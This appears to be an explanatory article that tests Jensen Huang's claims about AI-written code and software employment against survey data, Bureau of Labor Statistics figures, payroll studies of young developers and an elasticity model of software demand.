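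Professionals also find AI output hard to check. Giray and colleagues surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. The practitioners' main complaints included unreliable output, the effort of checking it, and security. Most of their teams had no objective measure of quality or productivity, so the benefits they reported are largely impressions.

How well an untrained person can do depends on what the software is for. Someone who wants a seating planner for one wedding can see everything that matters on the screen, and if it fails, they can move the names by hand. For software like that, Huang is right. A page that holds strangers' phone numbers or takes their money can look finished and still have a serious fault, so its owner would be wise to pay someone competent to review it, even if an AI agent wrote every line.

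### How much code AI writes

The forecast that Huang called wrong at the All-In Summit in September 2026 sounds like one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software was for and how to design it. Huang named no forecaster and gave the period as six to twelve months, according to Sina's *黄仁勋：90%代码由AI生成并没有发生* (2026).

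For the software industry as a whole, Huang is almost certainly right about the original deadline, which passed in September 2025. In the survey by Giray and colleagues, carried out around that time, 20% of practitioners did not use generative AI for their work. If everyone produced the same amount of code, AI could have written at most 80% of it. To reach the forecast 90%, the users would have had to leave every line to AI and each produce 2.25 times as much code as a non-user. The sample was small and not random, but the forecast was too far off for that to explain the gap.

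The actual share was probably much lower. Simone Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), trained a program to recognize AI-written Python and ran it on code posted to GitHub, the main site for sharing software. They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions from American contributors at the end of 2024, and less in the other countries they studied. Use has grown since then, and agents write whole programs instead of the lines that earlier tools produced, so the figure for late 2026 must be considerably higher.

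Much of the dispute arises because the two sides are talking about different people's code. Amodei's prediction was close for the leading AI companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later, Amodei said that the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every day a person works, though that measures effort and not the share of code.

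The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. Agents quickly write long test files and routine connecting code, which raises their share without replacing much human thought, while an engineer who deletes a thousand unnecessary lines adds nothing to the human share. According to Sina, Huang joked at the same event that his favorite key is backspace, because the best software is usually smaller. At Google or Anthropic, the people asking for the code are mostly engineers who can read it, so a figure of 90% there is very weak evidence of what a salon owner would get.

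## What has happened to programming jobs

US government statistics count computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations, but headlines about programming jobs often mix them up. Since 2022, the number of programmers has fallen while the number of developers has grown. A programmer mainly writes and tests code to someone else's design. A developer finds out what customers need, designs the software and maintains it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, though some developers also write the code.

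The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 developers in 2025, 1.4% more than the 1,693,800 that O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives for 2024. Their median pay was $135,980 a year. Programmers are a much smaller group, with 121,200 jobs in 2024 by the bureau's count and median pay of $100,390.

In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that programmer employment had dropped 27.5% in about two years, to its lowest level since 1980. It was about half its early-2000s peak of more than 700,000. That is still nearly three times the bureau's 121,200, because Fortune's figure comes from a survey of households and the bureau's comes mainly from employers. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) includes a table in which developers outnumber programmers by nearly five to one in the 2022 household survey. In the bureau's 2024 figures, the ratio was fourteen to one. The loss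 of programmers between 2022 and 2024 is too small to explain the difference, so many people who call themselves programmers must have employers who call them developers. Some of the drop in programmer employment is therefore probably due to changes in job titles.

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, avoided the problem by grouping together all the occupations that rely heavily on programming, including web developers and database administrators. Employment of these coders grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about 1% a year afterwards. To check whether coders just happened to work in struggling industries, Crane and Soto calculated how many there would be if they had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. Actual employment fell behind that number, and after this adjustment growth was still about three percentage points a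 year lower than before ChatGPT. This suggests that much of the slowdown was specific to coders, but the method can't separate the effect of AI from the end of an earlier hiring boom, and coder employment is still fairly close to its pre-pandemic trend.

In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026), an economist at Boston University, counts 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Their number rose about 19%, compared with roughly 3% for Crane and Soto's whole group of coding occupations. Other occupations in the group must have shrunk, or some of their workers must have been retitled as developers.

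### Projections and Huang's 10%

Huang said in July 2026 that software engineering jobs were growing by 10% a year. In its latest projection, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects developer jobs to grow by 10% over the decade from 2025 to 2035, or about 1% a year. At Huang's rate, the United States would have almost 4.5 million developers in 2035, while the bureau expects 1,892,600. Huang can't have taken his figure from this projection by mistake, because the bureau published it on 27 August, after he spoke, and its previous projection was 16%.

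No US employment count comes close to his figure. Even Bessen's shows growth of only about 5% a year. Job postings come closer, with software postings on Indeed up 14% in the year to April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But postings can rise quickly from a low level without employment growing much.

The bureau has lowered its outlook for developers in each of its last two projections. The figures in the table are the bureau's, except the latest one for programmers, which comes from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*.

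| Projection period | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +18% | −10% |
| 2024–34 | +16% | −6% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | −7% |

A year ago the bureau expected 1,961,400 developers in 2034, but it now expects about 69,000 fewer in 2035. It still projects that developer jobs will grow much faster than the 3% for all occupations, partly because it expects AI products and computer security to need more software. It expects about 95,300 openings for developers a year, but WageDex calculates that about 82% of these will be to replace people who retire or change occupation.

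### Vacancies

Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, says the labor market peaked in May 2022. Vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, began falling before ChatGPT's release, so AI did not start the slump.

Software postings later partly recovered. By mid-2026 they were almost 15% higher than in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, but still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Postings for all occupations fell 7% over the same period. Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing of the rise in software postings a coincidence that "cannot be ignored". But Claude Code was only a preview when it was released, and few employers can have changed their hiring plans because of it at that point.

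Senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs in both groups. In early 2026, 69.3% of software postings were for senior positions, compared with about 14% of postings in all occupations, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

The recovery may already have stalled. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, November 2026) reports that open engineering roles at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the year before the report. There were fewer open roles in November than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired in 2022.

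Since January 2024, engineering openings in Rachitsky's data have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. He concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. Employers may instead be advertising more jobs that they are less intent on filling. Research by Emma Wiles and John Horton suggests that AI leads them to do this by making advertisements easier to write. The two figures also cover different markets, since the openings are global and the hires are American.

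A workforce can grow while hiring falls if fewer people leave. This seems to be happening across the US economy, and it is hardest on people who don't have a job yet.

### Developers in their early twenties

The best evidence on young developers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used anonymized data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or firing. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. They then compared workers of different ages within each group.

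By September 2025 the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had grown. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) says the fall began in 2024, which makes it look much faster than it was. In July 2026 Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest.

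Workers leave this age group when they turn 26, so it shrinks if firms hire fewer graduates, even if nobody loses a job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in their August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that firms were hiring fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that young workers there were not leaving their firms more often than before.

The revision's headline figure of 19% covers all the highly exposed occupations, including customer service and accounting, while the 20% figure is for developers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the highly exposed occupations and grew about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the highly exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

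### Causes other than AI

Higher interest rates are one possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and firms that pay more to borrow often postpone projects and hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to decline after the first rate increase but before ChatGPT's release.

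Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than jobs such as construction. They estimated that young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 17.9 percentage points behind those in the least exposed, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates reduced the gap only to 17.8 points. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software companies. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

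Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that AI can't explain all of the timing. When they compared workers within the same firm, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, the decline became significant only in 2024. They attribute at least part of the earlier fall to other causes, and describe the drop in young developers as "a consequence of various factors". This fits with AI tools being much less capable in 2023. However, the within-firm results have since become more sensitive to choices in the analysis, as they acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

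Excess hiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. Reversing that rise accounts for 13 points of the fall and leaves 17 unexplained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also removed every computer occupation from the data, and the estimate barely changed. This suggests the pattern extends beyond technology jobs, but the test can't explain what happened to developers because it excludes them. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and both that and AI may have reduced young developers' employment since.

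The reply on offshoring has the same weakness. Companies whose staff work from home can often hire abroad instead. But the gap also appears in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. That is good evidence against offshoring as the general cause, but weaker evidence about software, because software work is much easier to move abroad. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data.

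Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the result more than any other adjustment, halving the estimated gap from about 18 points to 9. Something other than AI could have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. AI could also have hurt graduates in particular, since language models are good at supplying the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job.

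The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data and only 2 in a national census survey. But in professional, information and financial services, which employ at least half of all developers, the two sources roughly agree, at 23 and 21 points.

The best reason to think AI plays some part in the fall is the way people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a whole task or works through it with Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand the task over, and this link was weaker among older workers. Interest rates alone would not produce that pattern. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers since 2024, but the evidence doesn't show by how much, and most of the fall before then had other causes.

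### How juniors become seniors

Companies can hire senior engineers only if someone first hired them as juniors. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six experienced engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. They conclude that beginners are losing the work they used to learn from, such as small bug fixes and routine features, because senior engineers can now give it directly to an AI. Students also lose practice at university, where using AI has become normal and is hard for one person to refuse. Yu and Moon think that neither the engineers nor the students see the problem well enough to correct it, and that companies and universities will have to set aside work for beginners to learn from.

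South Korea may be an extreme case. Its large technology companies used to recruit beginners in yearly cohorts and have mostly stopped. Yu and Moon found their participants through personal and professional contacts. None of the juniors had started work yet, so the interviews are better evidence of how seniors now hand out tasks than of what juniors learn in a job. But their account fits what Bastos and Ribeiro heard from juniors in Brazil.

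Each employer has a reason to avoid training juniors, even if all of them would be better off with more trained engineers. A company that spends two years training a graduate may lose them to a competitor that spent nothing on training. If AI does a junior's routine work for less, that work also no longer offsets part of the cost of training them.

Huang expects the shortage of junior posts to end by about 2028. Recent figures don't yet support this. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations grew by four points in the eleven months to June 2026, and Indeed's entry-level postings in all occupations fell 7.5% in the year to May. But technology companies are advertising for far more recruiters, which Rachitsky thinks may come before a rise in engineering hires. Falling enrollment will eventually reduce competition for junior jobs, but students who started a four-year degree in 2025 won't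 graduate until 2029.

### When higher productivity creates jobs

Huang's argument that higher productivity leads to more hiring depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1.5, a 1% fall in price increases the amount sold by about 1.5%.

Suppose AI multiplies each developer's output by A, and competition brings the price down to 1/A of what it was. With a constant elasticity, customers buy A^e times as much software. Each developer makes A times as much, so the number of developers changes by the factor

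A^e / A = A^(e−1)

If AI doubles each developer's output (A = 2), the results are:

| Elasticity e | Software sold | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 29% fewer |
| 1 | 2 times as much | no change |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 41% more |

The case where e is above 1 is called the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power.

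Bessen believes that software has been in this position for decades. Real output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, but employment still grew because total output rose faster, by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year up to 2022 and 6% a year since. Putting these rates into the formula gives an elasticity between about 1.5 and 2.3. That is too high because it attributes all the growth in demand to falling prices, when people also bought more software because they got smartphones and moved their shopping and banking online. These figures are consistent with a true elasticity below 1.

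Elasticity can also change. Bessen's example is textiles. Machines reduced the labor needed for each yard of cloth throughout the nineteenth century, but employment still grew because people bought so much more cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts no longer raised sales enough to keep the workers employed. Software may be a long way from that point, but the speed of change also matters. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run, after businesses have had time to develop new products. If AI doubles output per developer in two years and customers take ten years to find uses for the extra software, many developers could lose their jobs in the meantime.

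The formula also assumes that customers receive the whole saving, but AI companies may keep some of it through their fees. And it treats all developers as interchangeable, so a 41% rise in total employment could include no new jobs for 22-year-olds.

The formula's most serious omission is software made without developers. For any e above 1, it predicts that jobs grow without limit as AI improves, so it predicts the most jobs at the point where AI can make software without workers. Bessen considers that point remote because people still have to design products and check that they work, but he wrote in March 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

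A simple correction changes the factor to (1 − s) × A^(e−1), where s is the share of software that customers or agents make without employing a developer. With A = 2 and e = 1.5, the 41% gain disappears when s reaches about 29%. A salon owner who gets her own booking page from an agent adds to s, and so would most of Huang's billion coders. As people make more of their own software, demand elsewhere has to grow more for his forecast about engineers to come true.
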